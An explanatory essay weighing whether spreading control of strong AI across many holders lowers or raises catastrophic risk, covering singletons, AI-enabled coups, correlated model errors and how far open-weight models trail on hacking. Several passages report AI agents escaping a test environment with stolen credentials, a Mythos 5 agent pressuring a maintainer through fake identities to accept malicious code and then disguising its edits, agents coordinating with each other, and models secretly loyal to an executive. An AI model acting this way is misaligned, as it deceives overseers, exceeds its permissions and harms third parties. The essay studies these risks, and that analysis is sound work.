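# Would decentralised control of strong AI reduce catastrophic risk or create new threats?

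## What does it mean to decentralise control of strong AI?

Control of strong AI is decentralised when many independent people or organisations each run their own powerful AI and no one can overrule them all. Strong AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most intellectual work, including AI research. The usual alternative is a single project, run by a company, a state or a group of states, that controls the strongest system and decides who may use it and for what. Researchers, company founders and governments disagree about which arrangement is more likely to lead to catastrophe.

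Suppose one project owns a model that can do the work of a large team of virologists, programmers and AI researchers. Anyone who wants that work has to ask the project. If its managers blunder, or decide to use the model to take power, nobody else has anything comparable to stop them with. Now suppose the same model has several thousand holders, meaning people or organisations that can run and modify a strong AI without anyone else's permission. One holder's blunder no longer decides the outcome for everyone, but each holder now decides separately whether to help with a dangerous virus.

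### Singletons and multipolar worlds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the centralised extreme a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine that no rival could thwart, or a moral code that everyone had an interest in following and enforcing. A singleton can also contain many people with their own aims, as a liberal state does. Every singleton can solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent powers may be unable to solve.

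In a multipolar world, several powerful AIs or AI owners coexist and none dominates. Much confusion comes from treating "singleton" and "multipolar" as synonyms for "closed" and "open". A company with the best model is not a singleton unless it can stop its rivals from displacing it. A world in which two states and three companies own strong AI is multipolar, even though nearly everyone else needs an owner's permission to use it.

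Bostrom saw both the attraction and the danger of a singleton. When a single state goes bad, its neighbours may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or give its reformers a model to copy. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to do this, and it might last forever if surveillance let it suppress every internal challenger. Bostrom wrote that "all the eggs are in one basket", but he still thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

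### Five things that can spread

Control of AI has at least five important parts, which can spread separately: use of a model through a service, possession of its weights, the ability to modify it, the ability to train a better one, and the independence of AI agents. Bostrom makes a similar point about openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), where he describes it as having several dimensions, each a matter of degree.

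Use is the most familiar form of access. A person types a request, the model runs on the provider's machines, and the provider can monitor the exchange, refuse the request or close the account. These are examples of safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harm, which also include trained refusals and filters. Even a billion such users would include no holders, and the provider could cut off their access. The AI company Anthropic did this to its customers in 2026, when it suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

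Possessing a model means having its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them and a big enough computer can run the model. Open weights are weights that a developer has published for anyone to download, run and alter. Open source requires more. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* explains that, under the Open Source Initiative's definition, developers must also supply the complete training code and detailed information about the training data. Control, though, depends on who has the weights. Anthropic stresses, in a statement by its chief executive Dario Amodei, that nobody can withdraw weights after their release and that monitoring their use is very difficult.

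A person can have a model's weights and still lack the means to change them much. Truthout notes that people with enough expertise and computing power can remove a model's refusals or insert hidden backdoors, then redistribute the result. It adds that customising models at scale takes data centres and specialists, which corporations and agencies have and most individuals do not. Conversely, a provider can let customers fine-tune a model (train it a little further on their own data) without handing over the weights.

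Training a better model is harder still. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, take huge numbers of specialised chips. Nvidia leads the market for those chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the market for renting computers that contain them. Two developments could reduce this concentration. In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, so using a service gives some ability to copy it. In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. A holder with a good enough model might then need far fewer human researchers to build the next one, but would still need the chips.

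Lastly, control can pass to the software. An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps without a human approving each one. Most have an owner who can switch them off. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and reached the open internet. They had used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and taken the answers to a test they were being given. Nolan reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion and that OpenAI deactivated one of the models, which was unreleased. Nobody had approved the break-in, but OpenAI could still shut the models down. If an agent kept its own weights on computers it paid for, nobody would have that power. Such an agent, together with its copies and successors, forms a lineage. Its fitness is the number of running copies or successors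 it leaves, relative to its competitors.

The use of strong AI can be decentralised while its development stays concentrated. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, approached the performance of the American frontier on its debut in 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). A hospital with enough hardware could download it, adapt it to local records and keep running it whatever its developer later decided. If thousands of hospitals, firms and hobbyists did the same, use of the model would be highly decentralised. But a hospital that wanted a better model would have to wait for one of the few developers with the chips to train it, and that developer could decline to publish it, so the newest models might remain under the control of a few developers.

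### The catastrophes at stake

Bostrom divides the long-term dangers of AI into a control problem, which is getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, and a political problem, which is getting the people whom AI empowers to use it for the common good. Progress on one need not help with the other. An intent-aligned AI reliably does what its owner wants, even if the owner is a tyrant. Misuse is harm that people direct an AI to do. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can correct them.

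Decentralisation seems most useful against misuse by the few at the top. The AI Safety Book, an online textbook, calls this "top-down misuse", in which officials or elites with exclusive control of powerful AI could lock in their own values without regard to anyone else's. That becomes harder if many others have comparable systems. Bostrom agrees in general but describes an exception. If powerful computers are already plentiful and only one last insight separates existing AI from superintelligence, a small group could take everyone else's published ideas, add the missing piece and win outright. Had those ideas been kept secret, the group would have had to discover them too, and large organisations would have had the advantage.

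By contrast, decentralisation should increase the risk of misuse by the many. If each holder of strong AI has one chance in 10,000 per year of releasing an engineered pathogen, independently of the others, the yearly chance of at least one release among *n* holders is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. This is 0.01 per cent with one holder, about 10 per cent with a thousand and about 63 per cent with ten thousand. These numbers are invented, and equating them with the chance of catastrophe assumes that a single release would be enough to cause one and that nobody could block it, which advocates of wide access dispute. Bostrom worries that the assumption will hold at some level of technology, because making a destructive organism may become cheap while protection against it stays prohibitively expensive.

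War between owners requires at least two of them, so a secure singleton would remove the risk, and decentralisation is generally expected to raise it. But some of the danger of war comes from trying to centralise control. Bostrom warned that one nation trying to create a singleton by force, against opponents with significant powers of their own, could cause serious harm and risks, and that trying to prevent a singleton could do so too.

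The effect on loss of control is the hardest to predict. Optimists about decentralisation expect many AIs of similar strength, most of them under human control, to contain any that goes wrong. Pessimists expect that with more developers, more will be careless and the careful ones will have less time. Bostrom doubts that the AIs would contain one another. AIs built from the same open code may share the same flaw, and AIs that balance one another need not protect humans, just as competition among many *Homo sapiens* did little to protect other hominid species. A slower danger is that if nobody can coordinate the whole system, nobody can stop the fittest programs from multiplying, and it would be luck if those were also the programs people wanted more of.

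### From OpenAI's launch to the letters of July 2026

The modern dispute began with a press release on 11 December 2015, in which OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit research company with $1 billion in pledges. It said it believed AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and as broadly and evenly distributed as possible. The original text included the qualification "as is possible safely", which no longer appears on the company's page. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced that wording on the day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) also has it.

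In an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, then OpenAI's co-chairs, explained why they preferred many AIs to one. Altman argued that most people are good and together can contain the occasional villain, and that many AIs would contain bad actors in the same way. He warned that nothing could counteract a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else if it went wrong or a villain got hold of it.

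Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander quoted and attacked that interview in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Alexander thought that Musk and Altman were worrying about who would use a superhuman AI when the real difficulty was making one that anybody could use. The essay imagines a race between Dr Good, who tests an AI until confident that it is safe, and Dr Amoral, who wants to finish first. If Dr Good publishes along the way, Dr Amoral downloads the work and switches the AI on while Dr Good is still testing. Open publication therefore lets the most careless person in the world decide how soon the AI is switched on.

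Alexander conceded that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. His objection depends on control being difficult and on a hard takeoff, a sudden jump from below human ability to far above it. He also assumes in passing that Dr Amoral owns a supercomputer. This assumption matters because published research is of limited use to someone without the chips to train a model. The published weights of a finished model are much more useful, because someone else has already paid for the training.

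OpenAI's leaders accepted this argument earlier than the public knew. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the rival lab DeepMind, sent Musk the essay and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reprints the exchange from court records. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". Within about three weeks, the private aim had narrowed from spreading the technology to spreading its benefits. In a later post about Musk, OpenAI described its mission as building widely available tools, which decentralises use but not necessarily anything else.

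By August 2016 the discussion had moved beyond whether AI research should be open, and Krakovna (2016) asked in *Clopen AI* which aspects should be open and which closed. Bostrom favoured openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals. He worried more that openness about source code and science would bring competitors closer together near the end of the race. Suppose that making an AI safe takes six months of extra work after the AI is otherwise complete. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one whose nearest rival is a month behind would lose the lead by doing it, perhaps to someone who will skip it. The same holds if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

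The dispute flared up again in July 2026, when Kimi K3 alarmed American companies and US officials were reportedly considering banning US businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations released an open letter on 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, according to Truthout. The signatories argued that concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. They also admitted that developers cannot control weights after releasing them. Google and OpenAI signed within days, leaving Anthropic the only frontier laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and wanted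 mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

A day later, employees of the frontier companies published a second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* gives the full text and an early count of 1,224 signatures; Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories warned that automated AI research could produce systems no one can understand or control, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.

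OpenAI thus backed a letter for spreading AI and a letter for holding it back in the same week. Truthout reconciles the two by arguing that they apply to different levels of the industry, with adaptable models spreading through the economy while a small group keeps the most powerful systems. That is mostly right, but the open-weights signatories also asked policymakers to widen access to computing power and to keep "the frontier plural", which conflicts with the other letter's request to pace the frontier. Pacing requires finding everyone who can train a frontier model and getting all of them to agree, and both become harder with each new developer who reaches the frontier.

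## Why might many controllers be safer than one?

Much of the case for many controllers comes from what a single controller could do with a workforce that never refuses an order. Rulers today depend on soldiers to obey them, officials to collect taxes and engineers to keep the power on, and any of these people can refuse. If strong AI did all these jobs, a leader could rule without their cooperation.

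### Seizing power without accomplices

In *Extreme power concentration*, published by 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar points out that large undertakings have until now needed many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Their leaders have had to persuade all those people that the work was good, or at least acceptable. With AI workers, a small group could attempt something on that scale without persuading anyone else.

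Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar applied this reasoning to military takeovers in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They worry that AIs could be openly loyal to a head of state instead of to the law, that AIs could be secretly loyal to someone else, and that only a few people could have access to the AIs best at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

An executive at a leading AI company could give a model a secret loyalty by training it to do its job normally but favour the executive whenever nobody would notice. If the company used this model to help build the next one, the loyalty could pass to the successor. Several generations later, the army might buy a descendant to run its drones, which would obey if the executive ordered a coup. The executive may not need many drones, because a few battalions have sometimes taken a country by persuading the rest of the army to stay out of it.

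Other holders of strong AI could interfere with this plan at several points. They could examine the company's models with tools as good as the company's own, and so have a better chance of finding the hidden loyalty. The army could buy AI from more than one supplier. If the executive's AI tried to hack the rest of the armed forces, it would face defences that AIs of similar ability had built.

A company might also become too rich for any government to restrain. If a company with 1 per cent of the world's output doubled its output every year while everyone else's grew by 3 per cent, it would produce more than half of the world's output after seven years and more than 99 per cent after 14. No company today earns as much as 1 per cent, and 80,000 Hours calls such routes to power speculative. But a monopoly on strong AI would matter because it would give the company time to grow. If rivals got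 comparable AI after three years, the company would have only about 7 per cent of world output when they began to catch up.

Having two AI suppliers might not be enough, because rivals can check each other only if their interests differ. Hadshar imagines a US government project in which a fictional company, Apex, holds three of nine seats on the governing council and supplies the council's AI. The president proposes to block Apex's merger with its rival, Paradox. The council's models forecast economic collapse if the merger is blocked, and the proposal fails. Most citizens consult AI advisers made by Apex or Paradox, and these advisers tell them the merger serves the national interest.

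One could accept all of this and still doubt that spreading AI widely is the remedy. The outcome of a coup would depend mostly on who commands the army's AIs, and thousands of hospitals and hobbyists with their own models could do little against a robot army. A government could instead train military AIs to refuse illegal orders and require several officials to approve any use of force, even if one company made all the AIs. Many of Hadshar's own proposals are similar safeguards, such as audits for secret loyalties and protection for whistleblowers. Others would spread control, such as building data centres in democracies outside the United States, and sharing the strongest capabilities widely when that is safe and with trusted bodies such as Congress when it is not.

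Decentralisation also gives more people the means to attempt a coup, since everyone who controls a strong AI gets an obedient workforce. A sole developer, with no competitors, would also have less reason to neglect safety. Hadshar accepts this point about safety but replies that the struggle to become the sole developer could make everyone more reckless. 80,000 Hours leaves open whether concentrated power would make the other risks from AI better or worse on balance. I think it is right to leave this open, because the answer depends on how power becomes concentrated.

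### Mistakes that nobody can correct

A sole controller with good intentions could still be wrong. Hadshar asks what would have happened if the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. They did not become permanent, partly because rulers died and subjects could strike or rebel. A government run by AI could keep a dead ruler's values in force indefinitely, and its subjects would have no labour to withhold. If it governed the whole world, it would also lack the neighbours that Bostrom counted on to correct a bad state.

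*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI, adds that a single controller would also have more ordinary failings. Large institutions drift from their purpose and stifle new ideas. If one organisation has ultimate power, ruthless people will compete hardest to run it. That organisation will also probably spend less on red-teaming (attacking its own AI to find flaws) than a whole industry would, so a deceptive AI is more likely to go undetected.

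Whether extra developers reduce the risk from hidden flaws depends on how much damage one flawed AI can do. Suppose each developer has a 20 per cent chance of building an AI with a dangerous flaw that its tests miss. With one developer, the world has a 20 per cent chance of relying on a flawed AI. With five developers whose failures are independent, the chance that most of their AIs are flawed is only about 6 per cent, but the chance that at least one is flawed is 67 per cent. Five developers are therefore safer than one if a sound majority of AIs can contain a flawed minority, but much more dangerous if one flawed AI can cause a catastrophe by itself.

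The 20 per cent figure is invented, and the real figure could differ between the two cases. A monopolist could spend an extra year on testing without losing its lead. If that cut its risk to 5 per cent, it would do slightly better than the five competitors, even if a sound majority could always contain the rest. But a monopolist might also get lazy without competitors to expose its shortcomings.

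Defenders of central control can also point out that publishing a model is irreversible, while a controller who holds it back can still publish it later. This is a good argument for delay if the controller remains willing to give up control. Hadshar considers whether the people in charge might be decent, or so secure that they had no reason to repress anyone, but does not find this particularly compelling.

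### AIs that watch other AIs

The science-fiction writer David Brin thinks people already know how to restrain someone cleverer than themselves: someone attacked by a clever lawyer hires another clever lawyer. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), Brin proposed giving AIs separate, registered identities anchored in particular hardware, because an AI that can copy itself or change its name at will has no reputation to lose. AIs with fixed identities could build reputations, compete and gain by reporting one another's misdeeds.

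Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, puts more weight on people's ability to protect themselves. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued for speeding up defensive technologies, such as secure software and protection against airborne disease, especially those that work without a central authority deciding who is good and who is bad. If defences are strong enough, nobody needs an all-powerful guardian. How achievable this is depends on the balance between attack and defence, which may differ greatly between software and biology.

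Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has a more optimistic version of this argument. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to reconstruct the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. In their reconstruction, LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that is at least as smart as any AI trying to manipulate them and that blocks such attempts like a spam filter. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

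Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes that permanent control of superintelligent AI is impossible. Yampolskiy likens it to writing the most complex software ever made without bugs and keeping it that way for a century or more. Both men consider human extinction unacceptable, and they agree about what AI could do at the time. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. A spam filter that misses one message in a hundred is still useful because people can recover from its mistakes, but a defence against engineered pandemics with the same failure rate may not be.

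*Multipolar AI is Underrated* cites an example from computer security, seL4, as evidence that unreliable parts can make a reliable whole. seL4 is a microkernel, the small program at the core of an operating system that controls what other programs may access. It gives each component only the access its task requires, so an attacker who breaks into one component cannot easily reach the others. Mathematical proofs support this isolation, and systems built on seL4 withstood attacks in a challenge run by DARPA, a US military research agency.

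seL4 is an odd model for a world without a central authority. Its parts are safe from one another because the kernel has power over all of them, and because people have proved that the kernel works. Brin's lawyers also depend on a central authority, since the state enforces the judgments of the courts they argue in. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes checks and balances among people, states, companies and AI systems, but says explicitly that its scheme relies on the institutions of liberal democracies. If AIs are to keep one another in order, somebody probably has to stop the strongest from ignoring the rules or attacking its rivals. As Bostrom warned, somebody also has to make sure that this order is good for humans.

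### Depending on one supplier

In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of export controls that the US government had imposed over national security concerns (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Customers who had no part in the dispute lost access. After the government lifted the restrictions, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a limited group of approved US organisations, while Fable 5 could be released more widely.

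A country whose hospitals, power grid and army all ran on one AI model would suffer far more from losing it for a few weeks than most companies would. The supplier, or the government with authority over it, might win concessions just by threatening to cut the country off. A country with its own copy of the weights and its own data centres could ignore the threat, but one that had the weights and rented the computers would still depend on the computers' owner.

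However, the power that lets a supplier cut off a hospital also lets it cut off a terrorist, or withdraw a model after discovering a dangerous flaw. Buying from several suppliers in different countries would reduce dependence on any one of them while keeping this safeguard, though a customer would have to test the backup regularly for it to be much use in an emergency. I think dependence is a strong reason to have several suppliers, but a weaker reason to publish the weights of the most dangerous models.

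### Would many AIs fail together?

The five developers in the earlier example were safer than one because their failures were independent. Suppose instead that they all build on the same base model, which has a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw that affects all five, and that each developer's total risk stays at 20 per cent. The chance that most of the AIs are flawed rises from about 6 to 11 per cent, and the chance that all five are flawed rises from 0.03 to 10 per cent. The chance that at least one is flawed falls from 67 to 50 per cent, but this helps little if safety depends on the other four being sound when one is flawed.

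Real models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Picking at random among three wrong answers would have produced a match about a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. This is only indirect evidence about catastrophic failures, because a mistake on a multiple-choice test is very different from an attempt to seize power.

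Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs, may spread flaws that nobody can see in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models, which suggests that many AIs would be safer if they were built from different base models. Giving many people copies of the same open model would provide very little of this protection.

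### What Mythos 5 did in a July test

An incident in July 2026 bears on whether AIs might collude and whether even a leading developer controls its own systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked AI agents to find protected data on a simulated computer network. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

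In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project and used several fake identities to pressure one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

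AISI had made such behaviour easier. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it had not told the agents to avoid the internet, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) also reported. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. In August, AISI could not tell how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

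By October, AISI researchers had replayed the episode from a summary of what Mythos 5 had done so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the rate of attacks did not fall. When the researchers asked whether going ahead would be harmful, the model often answered that it would. But when it went ahead, its written reasoning tended to treat the target as simulated, a pattern AISI called motivated reasoning.

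Anthropic had not intended any of this, so the incident weakens the case for trusting one expert developer with everything. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic recalled three others, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and it later put the number at four. In those cases, an outside evaluator had told the model that it had no internet access but had connected it by mistake.

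But the incident is weak evidence for spreading control among thousands of less expert holders. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped every run within about an hour, and Anthropic said that its own systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. A hobbyist running a comparable agent overnight might have no security team and might not realise that something had gone wrong. However, the person who refused the malicious code worked for neither AISI nor Anthropic, which is some support for having many independent people able to refuse.

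The agents also helped one another. One of them left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left accounts and files that later agents found and used. This evidence is limited because the agents all had the same task and most of the misconduct came from one model. AIs working for rival owners would have less reason to cooperate. Still, Brin's proposal works only if AIs gain more from reporting each other than from working together, and this task gave them a reason to work together but no reason to report anyone.

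AIs from other developers would, to a large extent, have behaved differently. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. In Anthropic's replays from one point in the episode, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, against 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, according to Kumari. Yet other models also attempted unauthorised attacks in AISI's simulations, and The Indian Express lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI among the developers that have disclosed undesired behaviour by agents. The models' failures seem partly correlated, so a mixture of models would offer some protection, but less than if their failures were independent.

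### How experts rate the danger of centralised power

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 risks. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and each expert estimated severity only for risks they had relevant knowledge of.

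The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralisation by 2030 at 18.0 per cent on average if companies and governments carried on as before, and at 11 per cent if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8 per cent.

The 18 per cent chance of catastrophe covers outcomes other than world dictatorship. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy. Its definition of power centralisation also included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert could have been thinking of extreme inequality. The experts specialised in AI risk but had no proven record as forecasters. Some had volunteered, so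 the survey may have attracted people who were already worried. I put more weight on how they ranked the risks than on the percentages.

The ranking does not strongly favour either side. Without new precautions, the experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21.0 per cent chance of causing catastrophe and competition between developers or states 16.6 per cent. Wider control could make both worse, and the uncertainty ranges for these risks and power centralisation overlap heavily. With precautions, the figure for competition fell by almost ten percentage points, to 7 per cent, while that for power centralisation fell by only seven points. Saeri and colleagues could not tell whether such differences reflected how easily people could reduce each risk. One participant's reason for expecting concentrated power to persist was that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its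 benefits.

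## How fast does strong AI spread beyond its first makers?

In late 2026, anyone can download a model about as good as the best public model from three months earlier. Far fewer people can run it, because it needs several of the most expensive chips on the market. Only a few companies can train a better one. A newcomer therefore faces three hurdles: getting a capable model, running it at a useful scale and improving on it.

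### Getting a capable model

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long after the first publicly available closed model each major open-weight model reached the same score on a broad index of tests. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model it matched. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind at release, and Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

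These figures show each open model's lag at its smallest. By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the gap will keep growing until someone publishes a better open model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, allowed for this by averaging the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It combined each model's results on many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it then calculated how long ago the best closed model had scored no higher than that day's best open model. The average lag was four months.

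Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if its score could plausibly be as high, given statistical uncertainty. When it required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. Even that may understate the lag, because open models tend to do worse on tests that developers have not seen, and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

The general lag may not be shrinking. Epoch AI's earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, measured the gap in test scores instead. That gap fell from 8 percentage points in January 2024 to almost nothing in February 2025, then widened to 3.3 points by mid-2026, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*.

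### Measuring the lag in hacking

General scores can hide large differences in dangerous skills. The UK AI Security Institute published its first comparison of open and closed models at hacking in July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen of the tasks suited a technical person with little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience and eight an expert with more than ten. The models had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write.)

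At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. In one called The Last Ones, the attacker starts with a foothold and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

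AISI concluded that the open models were 4 to 7 months behind. Its unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but the extra attempts would be of little use if V4-Pro can never complete a necessary step.

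AISI put less weight on the network results because it had only a few networks to test on. It could not tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. The networks had no human defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It warned against applying its results to skills other than hacking. It did not know whether open models would soon match the leap in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

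### Kimi K3 and the harder tests

The first evidence on that question suggested they would not. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot released the model's weights. The main test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model scores higher the closer it gets to taking control of the program.

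Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against 76.2 per cent for the leading American models and 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The gap was widest for full control, the ability to run any code, which the American models gained on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws and Kimi K3 gained on none.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. But it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. If its true success rate were 10 per cent, an attacker who tried twenty times would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. Ten attempts give only a very rough estimate of that rate, and a real company might notice the first few failures.

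The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Customers get those models with the safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The gap in what an ordinary attacker could get from the models was therefore smaller than the scores imply.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, got much closer to the April models. Anthropic found that it produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

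### Why the lag depends on the task

How fast an ability spreads depends a lot on what developers train for. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise finding security flaws in controlled environments. Its predecessor was already closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model similar to a closed model from four months earlier in hacking, and to one from six months earlier overall. By contrast, Kimi K3 scored well on general ability but poorly on the hardest attacks.

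Public tests also make followers look closer to the leaders than private tests do. On a public set of school mathematics problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 98.6 per cent and Mythos Preview at 99.5. On a private test, in which models had to rewrite programs in another language, the scores were 41.7 and 80.1. Developers may train their models to do well on public tests, but the mathematics problems were also too easy to separate good models from better ones.

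Estimates of the lag differ even for the same model and the same broad skill. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems at hacking. In October, Barry used a different mix of tests and estimated a lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though The Straits Times notes that the tests were not identical.

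### Copying from a stronger model

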